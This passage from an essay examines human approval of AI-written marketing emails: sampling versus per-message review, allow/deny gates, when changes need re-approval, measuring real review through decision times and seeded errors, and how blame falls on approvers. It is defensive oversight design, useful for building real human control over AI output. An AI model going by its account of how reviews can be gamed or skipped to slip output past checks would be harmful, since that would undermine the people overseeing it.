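In his marketing newsletter, chiefmartec, Scott Brinker argues against reviewing every message, because messages would queue for the few people with the expertise to review them. A marketer could instead spend an hour defining the permitted claims, offers and kinds of personalisation, then review a sample of the results. Brinker would involve people more closely in decisions that are uncertain, have serious consequences or are hard to reverse. The newsletter's sponsor sells AI marketing software, but the argument about scarce attention holds regardless, since reading 2,000 new emails a day at 30 seconds each would take almost 17 hours.

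The case for approving each message is that people can't write limits for dangers they haven't thought of. If KFC's staff had written limits without thinking of Kristallnacht, the same alert would have gone out. Yan's experiment with user-written rules suggests that approvers can also be poor at writing limits.

Sampling finds these problems only after customers have received the emails. If two of the 2,000 daily emails contain a serious error and a reviewer reads 100 at random each day, the reviewer has about a 10% chance of reading at least one bad email on a given day. The chance of having read at least one reaches 95% after 30 days, and by then 60 bad emails have gone out.

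The two approaches can work together. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that first blocks anything on a forbidden list, then allows anything on a list of low-risk actions, and sends the rest to a person. A lender could forbid credit offers to customers on repayment plans, allow payment reminders built from approved sentences, and have a person review new credit offers to other customers. Too short a list of low-risk actions will cause approval fatigue because reviewers get too many requests, while too broad a list will let harmful messages go out unread.

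Any approval that sets limits on what the system may send should also include an expiry date, a cap on messages per customer and a way for staff to stop the system immediately.

| Change after approval | Fresh approval? |
|---|---|
| Wording, picture, price, link or linked terms | Yes, though the approver need only see the difference and the finished item |
| New segment or looser segment rule | Yes |
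| Segment size or makeup outside the approved limits | Yes |
| Customer unsubscribes or starts a repayment plan | No; the system removes them |
| More spending, more emails per person or a later closing date | Yes |
| Pause or lower spending | No |
| New model or prompt, with the approved text fixed | No |
| New model or prompt, with the system still writing messages | Yes, after testing the new version |

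Small corrections to the wording should still need approval, because even deleting the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, and software can't reliably tell which edits matter.

### Testing whether reviews are real

An approval record can be complete even if the approver did not review the campaign carefully. The lender can check for this by tracking how long approvers take to decide, what changes they request and what errors turn up after launch. It can also place known mistakes, called seeded errors, in review material to test whether the approver catches them.

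Decision time is the easiest measure to collect. The lender's packet takes about 42 minutes to review, so someone who approves it in three has skipped most of it. A long time proves less, since the approver may have left the page open during lunch, or deliberately if they know they are being timed. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests two warning signs: reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays constant, and reviews that don't get longer as the work gets more complicated. Approvers also get faster with experience, so these signs are only a reason to look closer.

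The number of changes requested is as hard to interpret as the approval rate, and an approver can raise that number by correcting punctuation. The lender should count changes to facts, offers and audiences separately. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. This measure is useful only until approvers learn that they can improve their score by opening a few links.

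Errors found after launch are closer to what the lender cares about, but a company will find very few if it never looks for them. Customers can't complain about mistakes they don't notice, such as being wrongly left out of an offer. Someone who didn't approve the campaign could check a random sample of sent emails each month, without knowing who approved them. A marketing team could still game this measure by classifying errors as "minor", so the person checking should decide how serious they are.

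Unlike the other measures, seeded errors give a known number of mistakes that the approver should have caught. Anthropic's dangerous command was a test of this kind. If the lender plants 20 errors over several campaigns and its approvers catch 14, the catch rate is 70%. With so few errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 85%. Catching 70 of 100 would narrow it to about 60% to 78%.

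The rate also gives a rough estimate of how many real errors the approvers miss. If they found seven real errors in the same campaigns, and real errors are as easy to spot as seeded ones, the campaigns contained about 7 ÷ 0.7 = 10 real errors and the approvers missed about three. The ends of the interval give a range of one to eight missed errors.

Seeded errors are often easier to spot than real ones because someone invented them to be found. An approver who catches a misspelled brand name may still overlook a missing consent rule. The lender should base its seeded errors on past mistakes, including wrong audiences and unsupported claims. It should also count how often approvers return sound material, since someone who returns everything will catch every seeded error.

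Approvers may also learn to look for the seeded errors instead of reviewing the campaign. If every seeded error is a wrong number, they will check the numbers and skim the rest. It helps to vary the errors and to keep them secret from the people who build the campaigns, who might warn a colleague. The lender should tell approvers that it runs these tests, but not when.

The most serious risk is that a seeded error reaches customers. To seed an error in the text, the lender can add an extra email to the packet, such as a 241st version that promises 24 months without interest. The launch system would have that version's digest on a blocked list and would block the email even if the approver approved it. Before launch, the approver would learn which emails were tests and confirm the final list without them.

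An error in a segment rule is more dangerous because it affects everyone in the segment. The lender should test such errors with an entirely fictional campaign, in a separate system that has no customer addresses and can't send email. Limiting a test to staff accounts isn't enough, because an edit can remove the limit, as in MoEngage's example.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers in these ways is workplace surveillance, and that the data could end up in performance evaluations. They also cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less useful once people try to score well on it. They suggest responding to missed errors with a break, a different task or more training. Small samples also make it hard to compare approvers. If one catches 14 of 20 errors and another catches 10, the difference could easily be chance, so the lender would do better to combine the results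 and judge the gate as a whole.

### Who gets the blame

A detailed record may mainly help a company blame its approver. If the campaign goes wrong, the company can point to Helen Marsh's name next to "approved" without asking why the system included customers on repayment plans or who wanted the campaign out that week. This is a practical example of Green's objection, and better records could make the problem worse by making the approver easier to identify.

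Companies can shift blame to each other in the same way. The Next Web's *Meta is pushing brands onto its AI ad tools* describes an Instagram advertisement for the outdoor retailer REI that showed a bicycle with two sets of handlebars. REI said Meta had "auto-enrolled" it in the AI feature that caused the error. Responding to complaints about its AI tools in general, Meta said its terms make advertisers responsible for reviewing the output. That is fair if the advertiser chose the tool and saw the result, but hard to defend if the tool was turned on automatically.

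The lender's record should therefore also cover other people's decisions. It should name who gave the instruction, who set the deadline and who was responsible for the segment rules, and state how many other requests the approver had that day. If Marsh had 12 packets that each took 42 minutes to read, she had more than eight hours of work, and whoever assigned it shares responsibility for what she missed.

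Separating roles can reduce the pressure to approve. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers not benefit from approval and that companies remove productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. At the lender, Marsh shouldn't report to the marketing director or earn a bonus based on the number of launches. Insider One's product doesn't enforce this separation, since its administrators can approve and launch their own campaigns. A small company with nobody to spare could pay an outside reviewer for its riskiest campaigns.

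Separation can also leave the approver knowing too little about the campaign, or caring too little whether it launches. An approver who is blamed for bad campaigns but never for delays has a reason to refuse anything unusual. The lender could track how long sound campaigns wait, as long as it doesn't make that figure a target for the individual approver.

Refusals need protection from being overruled too easily, because the people who want the campaign will often be more senior than the approver. On GitHub, if a reviewer has requested changes and isn't available, anyone with permission to edit the project can dismiss the objection, unless the project restricts who may do so. This lets work continue, but it would be a poor rule for a credit offer. The lender could allow only a named executive outside marketing to overrule Marsh, and require that person to sign the record and give a reason.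 The executive would then be the campaign's approver, and Marsh's refusal would stay in the record.

No software can stop a manager from quietly passing over an approver who often refuses campaigns. The lender's audit team could check each year whether people who refused campaigns lost approval duties, bonuses or promotions more often than their colleagues. With only a handful of approvers, this comparison would be weak evidence, so the audit team would also have to talk to the approvers.
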